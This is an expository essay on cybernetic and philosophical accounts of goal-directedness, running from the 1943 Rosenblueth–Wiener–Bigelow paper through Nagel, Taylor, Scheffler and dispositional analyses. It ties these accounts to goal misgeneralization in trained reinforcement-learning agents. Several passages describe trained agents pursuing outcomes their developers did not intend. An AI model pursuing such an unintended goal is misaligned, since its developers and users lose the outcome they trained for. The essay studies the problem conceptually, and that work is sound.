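# Goal Failure and Goal Indeterminacy: Can Feedback and Control Fix What a Trained Agent Is Aiming At?

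## Purpose defined as feedback

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, defines purpose without mentioning minds. On this account, a system has a goal when feedback steers it towards some outcome despite disturbances, so a thermostat or a homing torpedo can have a goal in the same sense as a cat chasing a mouse. Critics soon objected that people and animals often aim at things they never reach, and sometimes at things that do not exist, and that one piece of behaviour usually fits many different goals. The dispute now has practical importance because engineers train software agents by optimization instead of writing their rules by hand. A trained agent sometimes keeps its skills in new situations but uses them towards an outcome other than the one its developers trained it for. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it revives the old question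 of whether anyone can find out what a system is aiming at by watching what it corrects and what it holds steady.

### The 1943 definition

The account goes back to a short paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it started Wiener thinking about systems that act to reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one.

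In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) study an object only through its outputs (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its inputs (the outside events that modify it). They deliberately leave out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. They then divide behaviour into two classes and divide one of those again, making four such divisions in all.

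| Division | What decides it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A thrown stone is passive |
| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition | A homing torpedo; a roulette wheel |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | A homing torpedo; a snake's strike, too fast to correct |
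| Predictive or not | Whether the object extrapolates the path of its goal | A cat running to where the mouse will be; an amoeba following a source |

The second row defines behaviour as purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, the goal would be contact with the ship.

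The phrase "may be interpreted" is weak, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that the definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless". The paper defends it with physiology. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and the movement follows automatically. The paper therefore holds that the purpose of a voluntary action is a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. That may be right about people, but it does not obviously apply to torpedoes.

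Their contrast between machines is more useful. A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed toward any final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but anyone can fire a gun at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself performs. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. All three objects are useful and have designers with intentions, but only the torpedo changes what it does when the target ship changes course.

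This is where feedback comes in. Rosenblueth and his colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under the control of negative feedback, meaning that the margin of error between the object's present state and its goal drives the behaviour and restrains it from going too far. Their paper has no equations, but the simplest case of the idea fits in one. Write *x* for the controlled variable (the quantity the system keeps near some value), *r* for the reference value (the value it keeps it near) and *d* for a disturbance, an influence that would change *x* if the system did nothing:

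*dx/dt* = *k*(*r* − *x*) + *d*, with *k* greater than zero.

The bracket is the margin of error. With no disturbance, *x* settles at *r*. Under a steady push it settles at *r* + *d/k*, so in a system that responds strongly to error the push hardly shows. If *k* is zero nothing opposes the push and *x* drifts for as long as it lasts. A negative *k* gives positive feedback, in which each error feeds a larger one. (The engineer William Powers later redrew the feedback diagram around what the system senses.)

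Defining purpose as feedback avoids the standing objection to teleology, that it requires the future to act on the present. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, illustrates this with a toilet cistern. When the water level falls, the float falls with it and opens a valve. Water flows in, and the rising float shuts the valve again. The causes form a loop, but each one still comes before its effect.

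Feedback also does not guarantee success. Rosenblueth and his colleagues describe a machine built to run into a moving light. If it overshoots badly when the light moves, the stronger signal swings it back too far the other way, the swings grow, and the machine misses. They compare this with patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. When asked to bring a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient makes wider and wider swings as the glass approaches, and spills the water. The 1943 paper thus already describes behaviour that is directed at a goal but fails to reach it, although in both cases the goal is present and signals come from it throughout.

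According to the paper, any object that is to attain a goal must at some time have its behaviour directed by signals from that goal. This seems to conflict with the example of the snake, whose strike the paper classes as purposeful but without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on teleology in biology, resolves the tension by distinguishing a signal that only starts the behaviour from signals that continue to modify it. For either kind of signal, the goal has to be something in the surroundings that can send it, a point the philosopher Richard Taylor later emphasized.

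Defining purpose as feedback leaves a second weakness in place. In its closing pages, the paper defines the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so the definition still relies on interpretation. Negative feedback makes precise how an error governs behaviour once someone has said which state counts as the goal, but the observer still has to choose that state.

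### Plasticity, persistence and directive organization

Over the next two decades, philosophers of science tried to replace the observer's interpretation with patterns that anyone could test for. Tugby's *Teleology* sets out two terms from that work that have lasted. A system is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach the goal by different causal routes or from different starting points. Richard Braithwaite, who developed this idea in the 1950s, counted quite different environments as different starting points. A system is persistent if it can compensate, as it acts, for changes that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Persistence is central to the work of Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 book *The Structure of Science* gave the most careful version of the whole approach.

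Both properties can be tested by experiment. An investigator puts the system in varied situations and checks whether its behaviour changes in whatever way would still bring about the supposed goal. She can do this knowing almost nothing about the mechanism inside, but she has to start with a supposed goal.

Nagel called a system with these properties "directively organized". Human body temperature shows how his analysis runs.

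1. Name the system *S*, its environment *E* and a state *G* that the system is in or can reach. Here *S* is a human body, *E* is the air around it, and *G* is an internal temperature of about 37 degrees Celsius. Nagel also asks that *G* be distinctive of the system and no accident of the moment.
2. Pick out the parts or processes on which *G* causally depends and give each a variable. For the body these might be the rate of metabolism (*A*), sweating (*B*) and shivering (*C*). Their values at a given instant describe the state of the system at that instant.
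3. Suppose the body is at 37 degrees, and one variable changes in a way that would take it out of *G* if the others stayed as they were. A woman starts to run, her metabolism speeds up, and the extra heat would by itself push her temperature well above normal. Nagel calls such a change a primary variation.
4. Check whether the other variables change so as to make up for it. She sweats, the sweat carries heat away, and a little later her temperature is still near 37 or on its way back. If the parts compensate in this manner, the body is directively organized towards *G*.
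5. Add a variable for the environment and repeat. The air turns cold, she stops sweating and begins to shiver, and again her temperature holds.

A body can compensate only within limits. In cold enough water, a swimmer's temperature falls however hard she shivers. Nagel therefore held that a system is more directively organized when it can compensate for a wider range of primary variations.

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after any modest push in any direction, so it is both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel therefore added that the variables must be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball fails this condition because the laws of motion tie the force that returns it to the force that displaced it.

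His favourite contrast was the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed by letting in less steam as its spinning arms spread. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms. The two vary together only because of how someone has built the machine. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that no version of the condition succeeds. For example, gravity and magnetism are independent forces that both return a steel bob hung over a magnet to rest, yet the bob is still just a pendulum. If the condition instead requires the forces that disturb a system to be independent of those that restore it, it excludes most real goal-directed systems, which work by balancing the two. Tugby mentions an easier solution, which is to grant that the ball has a goal to a very low degree. The dispute matters most for simple systems, whereas with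 a homing torpedo the harder question is what exactly it is homing on.

### The machine's goal and its designer's

The cyberneticians rejected the obvious objection that the torpedo's goal belongs to the navy that built it and not to the torpedo. They did so partly on grounds of method. In a later passage quoted by Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener insist that a purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object's structure. A designer's intention is not among a machine's inputs and outputs, so it cannot make the machine's behaviour purposeful. The example of the clock had also shown that a designer's purpose is not enough to give a machine a goal.

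In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) give the converse case of a weapon that pursues victims its designer did not intend. The designer would say the weapon is for attacking the enemy, but an observer would see it steer towards someone else. If its goal were whatever the designer had in mind, we would have to say it was aiming at the enemy even while it chased someone else. They also imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and ask what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls drove the car, plainly expecting the answer "none".

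Many philosophers think there is a difference. Nahas sides with Hans Jonas, who charged cybernetics with confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out. On this view, a thermostat serves its owner's purpose but has none itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, draws a similar line between systems whose norms come from their own organization and systems whose apparent goals an observer or designer has assigned. These claims concern where a goal comes from and what makes it the system's own. They are compatible with what the weapon example was meant to show, that a missile may home on targets only because its programmers made it do so and still home on something they never chose.

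The critics do have a point about error, however. By the 1943 definition, a weapon that turns on the wrong people is still working properly towards its goal. It has made a mistake only by the standard of what the designer wanted. Wiener came to see the danger in this difference between the machine's goal and the designer's. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) quotes his 1960 warning that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

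### Trained agents

Training widens the gap, because the designer no longer writes the machine's rule of action. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward, an agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The developers write a *reward function*, which scores the agent's behaviour during training, and an optimization procedure repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the score. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets during training. For example, a cleaning robot might get a point for every patch of dirt it removes in a thousand simulated flats, all with wooden floors. Training never scores its behaviour on carpet, so there it does whatever the policy happens to produce.

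*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) rightly describes the cybernetic definition of goal-directedness as consistent with modern reinforcement learning. But a trained agent involves two feedback loops, which are easily confused. During training, scores change the policy. While the agent acts, its observations change its actions, and this can continue long after training has ended and nobody is computing a reward. A control criterion, meaning any rule that attributes a goal to a system because the system counteracts disturbances to some outcome, applies to the agent through the second loop. The outcome the agent maintains there may differ from the one that earned it reward, and both may differ from what its developers wanted.

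### Whether, which and reached

People who ask what a system is aiming at are often asking several questions at once. One is whether it has a goal at all, which is the issue with the ball in the bowl. Another is which goal it has, as with the weapon. A third is whether it reached its goal. The patient with the spilled water is a clear case of the third, since nobody doubts that he had a goal or what it was.

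It is not always clear which of these is in dispute. For example, the owner of a thermostat with a faulty dial sets it to 20 degrees, but it holds the room at 25, heating when the room cools and switching off when it warms. Has it failed to reach 20, or succeeded in reaching 25? Plasticity and persistence favour 25. Bedau objects that if those two properties were sufficient for having a goal, a defective system would have the wrong goal instead of failing at the right one. Someone who defends the control criterion can accept this and say that 20 was only ever the owner's goal. Much of the argument over goal misgeneralization is also about whether a system has failed at the intended goal or succeeded at a different one.

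A system's goal can also be unclear in two ways. Suppose a navy has tested its torpedo only on ships with their engines running. The torpedo hits them all, and nobody can yet say whether it homes on the noise or the hull. This is *underdetermination*, where the evidence so far does not settle which goal the system has, though there may well be a fact of the matter. Towing a silent ship past the torpedo would help. But suppose the engineers had run every such trial and traced every wire, and two descriptions of the goal still fitted equally well, with no further fact to favour either. That would be *indeterminacy*, where there is no fact of the matter about which goal the system has. More trials can help with underdetermination but not with indeterminacy. Telling the two apart requires a view about which facts could bear on the answer. Even if two goals fit all of a system's possible behaviour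 equally well, its inner workings or history might still favour one of them, if those facts count.

Nagel had related doubts about whether a system has a goal at all. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes him on physics before Newton, which treated falling bodies and rising smoke as heading for their natural places. Later physicists dropped these goals, which looks like better knowledge correcting a mistake. But Nagel also thought it at least an open question whether the distinction between systems with goals and systems without them always has an objective basis, and whether the same system might often be classed either way, depending on the analyst's perspective and assumptions.

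## When the goal is missed or does not exist

A woman has left her keys in a taxi. She doesn't know this and is searching her house for them, first her coat, then the kitchen table, then the gap behind the sofa. She is plainly looking for her keys, but she won't find them, and no signal from them reaches her. Since 1950 philosophers have used cases like hers against the cybernetic account of purpose. The argument runs as follows:

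1. On a feedback account, behaviour has a goal only if it reaches some outcome, or if signals from the thing aimed at steer it.
2. Some behaviour plainly has a goal although it reaches nothing and receives no such signal.
3. The account therefore leaves out real purposes.

The first premise combines two requirements, and not every feedback theorist accepts both. The objection about reaching an outcome applies to Braithwaite and Nagel, because they look at the different routes by which a system reaches its goal, and a system that never reaches its goal has no such routes. Under the 1943 definition, by contrast, behaviour can be directed to a final condition that never comes about.

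In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal only if the object is to attain it. The woman does not attain hers, so the requirement does not strictly apply to her. But this doesn't help them much, since it is hard to see what the margin of error could be if no signal from the keys ever enters the loop.

### The exchange of 1950

The dispute opened in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science, which printed a critique of the 1943 paper, a reply and a rejoinder. In the critique, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) called the paper original and provocative but objected to its definitions. The paper counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so an object that stays still while other things move around it would be behaving. Taylor also noted that "correlation", the central word in the paper's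 definition of a goal, appears only once and is not explained. Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A car that runs out of petrol beside a tree stands in a definite relation to the tree, so unless the definition requires something more, stopping there would seem to be the car's goal.

Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a dissertation on the rise and fall of cybernetics, retells another counterexample. Suppose a ship tows a torpedo by a rope tied to its nose. The torpedo will eventually hit the ship, and if a wave knocks it aside, the rope will pull it back into line, so Taylor argued that it should count as a teleological machine. He also doubted, more generally, that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Perhaps we say that a homing torpedo is aiming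 at a ship only because we know what people use torpedoes for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener were irritated. They complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper, dismissed some of his points as purely verbal, and criticized him for not saying what he took purpose to be. Malapi-Nelson thinks their strongest point was that Taylor still relied on a Newtonian picture of causes, whereas they were writing about complex systems in which causation is not linear. This difference in causation may distinguish a homing torpedo from one on a rope.

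They already had a simpler answer. In the 1943 classification only active objects can be purposeful, and a towed torpedo is not active because the ship supplies the energy that moves it. But they gave up this defence in their reply, which, as Nahas notes, revised the classification so that passive objects such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel could count as purposeful. That makes it hard to justify excluding the towed torpedo.

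Their example of a weapon that pursues the wrong victims is a better answer to the charge about human purposes, because an observer can identify its target without consulting the designer. The reply also begins to answer the problem of failure. Tugby cites it for the idea of testing a supposed goal in varied situations, and when many trials support the supposition, one miss doesn't refute it. This is enough to handle a torpedo that misses in one trial and hits in the next, but not a search for something that doesn't exist, because no trial can end in success.

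In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of his difficulties but thought the fundamental ones remained. Tugby traces the problem of failed and missing goals to this short piece. Taylor also warned against avoiding the problem by calling whatever state actually results the goal, which would make failure impossible. He thought the cyberneticians' own description of a goal would oblige them to do this.

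He then gave the account they had asked for, on which behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires some future thing and acts in a way it believes will help bring that thing about. This account covers the woman with the missing keys, because people can want things that aren't there and can be wrong about where to look. It also fits the way people know their own purposes. As Taylor remarked, an agent doesn't need to watch its own behaviour to find out what it is after.

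The difficulty is that Taylor used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. The evidence for the belief is that he sat down without checking. By the same standard, a missile that turns towards a decoy without checking might also have a belief, in which case the machines Taylor wanted to exclude would be purposeful. To exclude them, he has to say what else belief requires. His account also cannot give the cyberneticians what they wanted, which was an explanation of goals in terms that do not already involve them. Tugby doubts that mental notions such as belief meet that condition.

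### Overshooting

The objection covers several quite different kinds of failure, and the feedback account does much better with some than with others. It does best with the missile that overshoots. The continuous equation in the last section never overshoots a fixed target, because it has no delay between measuring an error and correcting it. A real missile corrects late. Suppose that it measures its error once a second and then steers back by *k* times that error. If *eₙ* is the error at the *n*th measurement, then

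*eₙ₊₁* = (1 − *k*)*eₙ*.

With *k* at 0.5, a missile that starts 10 metres to the left of its line is 5 metres to the left after one second and 2.5 after two. With *k* at 1.5, it swings across the line each time, but the swings shrink, from 10 metres left to 5 right to 2.5 left. When *k* is above 2, the swings grow. At 2.5, the missile goes from 10 metres left to 15 right to 22.5 left, and continues to swing wider until it loses the target. Engineers call such a system badly damped.

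This missile fails, but we can tell what it fails at without knowing what its designer intended. It steers towards the line at every step, and if the target moved, the line and all the later swings would move too. Signals from the target control the missile's behaviour throughout.

The cyberneticians learned from such failures. Nahas recounts that they saw a likeness between an overshooting machine and patients with cerebellar disease, which led them to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. They could use this comparison only because their theory recognised goals even in behaviour that failed to reach them.

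Theories built on plasticity and persistence have more trouble here. Each correction leaves the badly damped missile further off course, so it never compensates successfully or reaches its target. Its own behaviour therefore gives these theories no evidence of a goal. Tugby reports the philosopher Lowell Nissen's complaint that Braithwaite's theory and others like it are theories of "trial and success". The missile case suggests that this complaint is fair against an account based on outcomes the system actually achieves, but less fair against one based on which way the system pushes when something has gone wrong.

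### The missile and the flare

A heat-seeking missile has a sensor in its nose that registers the direction of the hottest thing in view, and fins that turn the missile toward it. If the pilot of the target aircraft releases a flare that burns hotter than the engines, the missile turns aside and flies into the flare. We would naturally say that it missed. Tugby uses a case like this to show that behaviour can be goal-directed without succeeding, and he holds that the missile's goal is still to destroy its target.

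The feedback account points to a different answer. The missile's steering worked perfectly. Once the flare was burning, the missile's path no longer depended on whether the aircraft turned or climbed, but if the flare had drifted left, the missile would have followed it. The signals came from the flare, and the missile reached it. If the missile's goal was to reach the hottest thing in view, it succeeded, and the air force that fired it failed.

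Taylor would probably have seen this as evidence for both of his suspicions. Saying that the missile failed reads the air force's purpose into it, and saying that it succeeded seems to treat the result as the goal, which he warned against. But a control criterion does not have to count every result as a goal. Suppose that the missile had run out of fuel and dropped into a field. The result would have been landing in the field, but the missile would have done nothing to get there if the wind had carried it elsewhere. It did steer toward the flare. For a simple heat-seeker, then, "it succeeded in reaching a heat source" seems the better description because of how the missile would have responded to changes, not because it ended up at the flare.

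The verdict is less clear for a more discriminating missile. Suppose a newer model compares the heat it receives at two wavelengths, ignores anything that glows like an ordinary flare, and keeps flying towards the aircraft. Then someone builds a flare that imitates an engine at both wavelengths, and the missile follows it. Because this missile ignored flares and pursued aircraft on other flights, there is now a reason to say it failed that does not depend on the air force. Someone could still insist that it succeeded because it was only ever pursuing things that glow like engines, and its behaviour on this flight does not refute that claim.

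### Things that are not there

In both missile cases, something real is sending signals. The woman searching for her keys receives no signal, but the keys exist and one could reach her, such as a call from the taxi driver. In other searches, no signal is possible because the object does not exist. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers called it Vulcan and spent decades looking for it, sometimes during eclipses, when they could search the sky close to the sun. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the orbit without one.

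The feedback account, taken literally, cannot describe this search as directed at Vulcan. Tugby gives the similar case of scientists looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist, and explains that their search cannot be plastic because there are no routes to the element. The problem looks even worse for negative feedback. Nissen and the philosopher Justin Garson have both argued that a feedback system, more or less by definition, adjusts its behaviour to input from its target. If so, a system has no feedback with respect to a target that does not exist.

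Israel Scheffler, who took up Taylor's objection in 1959 and again in a 1963 book, has an example that extends the problem to cases where no object is missing. As Tugby retells it, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door and seems to be trying to get out, but the door never opens. The dog, the door and the country outside all exist, and the dog can probably smell the air coming in under the door. The missing element is a state of affairs, the dog's being outside.

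Many goals are of this kind. They are states of affairs rather than things, and a state of affairs that doesn't yet exist cannot send a signal. This is true even of simple feedback devices. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains feedback with a toilet cistern, whose float responds to the current water level. The float receives no signal from the full tank, because there is no full tank while the water is low. The phrase "signals from the goal" was made for torpedoes, whose goal is a reachable, noisy object, and it never accurately described a thermostat. If the argument from missing signals worked, it would also prove that a cistern has no feedback, so Scheffler's dog does not show that feedback systems are unlike animals.

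### Two replies

A defender of the feedback account can say that we should judge a single failure by what systems of that kind usually do. This works well for the badly damped missile. Other missiles of the same design hit their targets, so this one has the same goal but a faulty setting. The reply works similarly for the dog, since most dogs that paw at doors go through when someone opens them.

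One problem with this reply is deciding how often "usually" has to be. Many predators miss more prey than they catch, yet their hunting is still aimed at catching prey. The reply also attributes goals rather freely. *The Engineering of Purpose* notes that when a cistern's valve jams, the owner has to fill the tank by hand. Cisterns usually keep themselves full, so by this reply the broken one is still directed at being full, even though it no longer does anything. The worst difficulty is saying what makes a system a member of its kind. For a missile, the obvious answer is its blueprint or construction, but the cyberneticians had proposed to study behaviour without looking at either.

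Looking at what usually happens does not tell us whether a heat-seeking missile that chases a flare is aiming at aircraft or at the hottest thing in view. Most missiles of that model may well have hit aircraft, but on those flights the aircraft was also the hottest thing in view, so we would expect the same hits with either goal. The usual outcome doesn't help much with the search for Vulcan either. One earlier search for a planet inferred from a disturbed orbit had succeeded, when astronomers found Neptune in 1846 where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. If we group the search for Vulcan with that one, the usual outcome implies that its goal was to find some planet or other. That is close but too general, because the astronomers were looking for a particular planet inside Mercury's orbit, which nobody ever found.

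The other reply is that a guiding signal need not come from the thing aimed at. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* discusses everyday goals, such as finding misplaced car keys, and argues that past experience guides us in these cases, not a future event. The woman in the house remembers where she has left her keys before. She tries the coat, finds the pocket empty, and moves on to the table. Her behaviour changes with its results, so there is feedback, but the signal comes from an empty pocket. The search for Vulcan worked in the same way. Astronomers used irregularities in Mercury's orbit to decide where to point their telescopes, and after each blank result they looked again under other conditions.

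The idea of feedback does not require signals from a goal-object. Taylor himself offered a paraphrase on which negative feedback exists when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing, and this does not mention a goal-object. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) had also accepted a snake's strike as purposeful although nothing corrects it on the way. The feedback account therefore loses little that it needs by dropping the requirement for signals from the goal, and it can then cover the dog, the keys and the planet that never existed, the cases where appealing to the usual outcome is weakest. The badly damped missile did not need this change, because signals from its target were reaching it all along.

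The argument that the missile succeeded rested partly on the fact that its signals came from the flare. But if a signal can guide a search without coming from what the searcher is after, then heat from the flare may have misled a missile that was after an aircraft, just as the jingle of somebody else's keys might lead the woman into the next room. She would look at the strange keys and carry on searching, though, whereas a simple heat-seeker has no further test to apply. That remains a reason for saying that the missile got what it was after.

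If guiding signals can come from anywhere, they no longer identify the goal. An empty pocket gives the same signal to someone looking for keys, a glove or a train ticket. Defenders of feedback have since proposed that the goal is identified by a reference value inside the system, an inner representation of the goal, or facts about what the system would have done if things had gone differently. Tugby illustrates the difficulty with his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept through it. Since nobody came, no outcome shows whether he wanted milk, a game or a cuddle. Tugby thinks there should still be a fact about what the baby wanted, and that a theory based only on behaviour will have trouble explaining what that fact consists in.

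## When many goals fit the same behaviour

On a theory that requires success, a system's goal is easy to identify, because it is the outcome that the system keeps reaching by different routes. Tugby explains in *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) that Scheffler saw Braithwaite could begin to make room for failure by dropping this requirement. But without a reached outcome to identify the goal, an investigator can't tell from the behaviour which goal the system missed, because indefinitely many would fit. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals, and people who try to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour face the same difficulty.

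His example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole. Anyone would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but it might crouch in the same way to catch a bird. Since nothing comes out of the hole, what happens fits both goals equally well. Braithwaite and Nagel wanted to do without mental notions, so they could not reply that the cat knows what it is waiting for.

Tugby thinks the difficulty is more than a lack of knowledge, as in his example of the crying baby. He calls it underdetermination, but if a goal consists only in a pattern of behaviour, and that pattern fits two goals equally well, then it is also indeterminacy, because there is no fact about which of the two goals the agent has.

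### What the cat would have done

The obvious reply is to look beyond what happened. No mouse appeared, but if one had, the cat would have pounced, and if the mouse had dodged, the cat would have chased it. Philosophers call a statement of this kind, about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, a *counterfactual*. In his 1976 book *Teleology*, Andrew Woodfield considered how someone with Braithwaite's views, which he did not share, might use counterfactuals to define a goal. Roughly, the goal of a piece of behaviour is the outcome in which it would have ended if no obstacle had stood in the way. Woodfield counted the absence of something essential as an obstacle too, so the missing mouse is one. Tugby spells out a simple version for the cat, which in slightly different words is:

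*The cat is crouching in order to catch a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it by persistent means.*

The last phrase requires the cat to adjust to whatever the mouse does, so a mouse that blundered into its jaws would not count. No mental term appears on the right-hand side. The approach also suits the theorists it was meant for, who used counterfactuals themselves. Nagel described how the body regulates water in the blood in terms of what the kidneys, muscles and skin would have done if there had been more water or less, and Gerd Sommerhoff used counterfactuals in his definitions as early as 1950.

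Scheffler objects that, by the same definition, a cat crouching at a mousehole is trying to get cream. If someone put a bowl of cream within its reach, the cat would go to it, going round a chair if one was in the way. Further observation won't show which goal the cat has, because it would pursue a mouse if one appeared and cream if it were offered. A cat is ready to pursue many things that have nothing to do with what it is doing at the hole.

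A defender could tighten the definition by requiring that the crouching help bring about the outcome. Crouching puts the cat where it can seize a mouse, but the cat would have to stop crouching to reach cream on the other side of the kitchen. This requirement rules out the cream, but more plausible goals remain. If a vole came out of the hole, the cat would pounce on it, and the crouching would have helped. The cat might be after a mouse, a small animal or simply something to eat, and the tightened definition is compatible with all three.

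### When the test destroys the goal

In the cream example, the counterfactual analysis implies a goal that the cat doesn't have. The analysis can also miss a real goal. Scheffler's dog paws at the closed door of its cave, and a defender of the analysis will say that the dog would leave if the door opened. Tugby, developing an objection of Nissen's, supposes that it is freezing outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay. The counterfactual is then false, even though the dog was trying to get out when it pawed at the door.

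The cat's goal could vanish in the same way. Suppose its owner would hand it some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Nissen described similar cases in 1981, including a person who is trying to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating, and another who wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle straight away. Tugby groups the weightlifter with the others, though the weightlifter presumably still wants to lift the weight and has only lost the ability to.

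Perhaps the dog's goal was to get out into tolerable weather, as may be true of some dogs. But by the same reasoning, we would have to add to the goal every other circumstance that might have made the dog turn back, including wolves and dishes of salmon. It seems wrong to say that a dog pawing at a door has a goal with all those conditions.

### A bird that wounds

In a 1984 critique of Nagel, Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that "systematically misses its target, generally only wounding rather than killing". By hypothesis, the bird is trying to kill. Unlike the cat, which would lose interest when prey appeared, the bird follows the animal through every turn, but it reliably wounds its prey and would do so on other hunts. The counterfactual analysis therefore seems to imply that wounding is its goal. The bird has no owner, so a defender of the control criterion cannot assign the missed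 goal to one, as they could with the faulty thermostat.

Nagel's side has a better answer than this suggests, because an analysis that considers all of a bird's responses, and not only the usual result, can tell a bird that is trying to kill from one that is trying only to wound. The first would probably strike again at an animal that was still moving, and eat one that died. The second would leave its victim alone once it was hurt, and would strike more gently at a mouse than at a hare. To restore the objection, a critic would have to describe a bird that never strikes twice, never eats what it kills and never holds back. But then it is no longer obvious that the bird is trying to kill, unless facts about its internal workings or the history of its species settle the matter, and an analysis based on behaviour leaves those facts out.

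### Fragile glasses and live wires

Tugby points out that philosophers have had much the same argument about *dispositions*, properties such as fragility and solubility that concern what a thing would do in certain conditions. A glass can be fragile for years and never break, just as a cat can hunt all night and catch nothing. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if something struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this kind of analysis. Many philosophers later rejected it because of counterexamples that closely resemble the cases of the cat, the dog and the bird.

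A *fink* removes a disposition, or supplies a missing one, when the test for it begins. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a machine that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but current would not flow if a conductor touched it. The machine can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact. The frost outside the cave and the owner's salmon are finks for goals.

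Some philosophers find such cases suspicious because of the timing. They argue that if the wire stays live for a moment after contact, some current must flow, and if it goes dead at the instant of contact, the case may be too far-fetched to trust. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, answered that many dispositions take time to do their work, so something can remove them partway through. A fast circuit-breaker does this to a wire's disposition to electrocute someone. The same answer applies to goals, because persistent pursuit takes time. The dog may take two steps towards the open door before the cold reaches it.

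An *antidote* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. *Unfinkable dispositions* explains that a remedy for a poison interferes with the process that leads to death but does not remove the poison's *causal basis*, roughly the property that makes it poisonous. Similarly, packing material keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. Tugby suggests that Ehring's bird could be a case of this kind. If its prey cast unusual shadows that disorientated it, the bird would be unable to kill, but its goal would be unchanged.

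A *mimicker* produces a disposition's usual effect in something that lacks the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a distinctive noise when struck. Someone nearby who hates styrofoam would hear the noise and tear the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck. Tugby counts the cat and the cream as mimicry, since the cat would act as if cream had been its goal. The comparison is imperfect because the styrofoam hater intrudes from outside, whereas the cat would get the cream by its own efforts and in the way cats normally do. Lewis excluded the styrofoam case by requiring a fragile thing to break through a direct and standard process, but a similar requirement would not exclude the cat's case.

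### Unless an obstacle intervenes

Woodfield could reply that the frost, the salmon and the shadows are all obstacles, and that his definition sets obstacles aside. But he would then have to say what an obstacle is. He could list every circumstance that would keep the dog in the cave, but the list might never end. Or he could define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome. Then, as Tugby objects, Woodfield's definition means only that the dog would leave unless something stopped it, which is trivially true.

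The same is true of any other outcome. If the lack of a bird counts as an obstacle, then the cat would also catch a bird unless something stopped it. By the same reasoning, a pebble would fly to the moon unless something stopped it. The proviso "unless something stopped it" was supposed to help select one goal for the cat, but on this reading it gives every goal to everything.

Other provisos assume what they are supposed to explain. One could require that the dog's goal not change when the door opens, but that uses the word "goal" to define a goal. Requiring ideal conditions is less obviously circular, but it is hard to say why a frost is not ideal, except that it makes the dog give up its goal. Tugby therefore suspects that we would need to know the goal before we could apply the proviso.

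Statistics might avoid the circle. In 2008 David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. This works well for the dog, because most doors do not open onto a deep freeze, but it makes matters worse for the cat. Suppose the cat would catch the mouse in three out of ten cases when one appeared, and would get the cream in all ten cases when someone put down a bowl. On the proportions alone, cream is a better candidate for the cat's goal than the mouse is.

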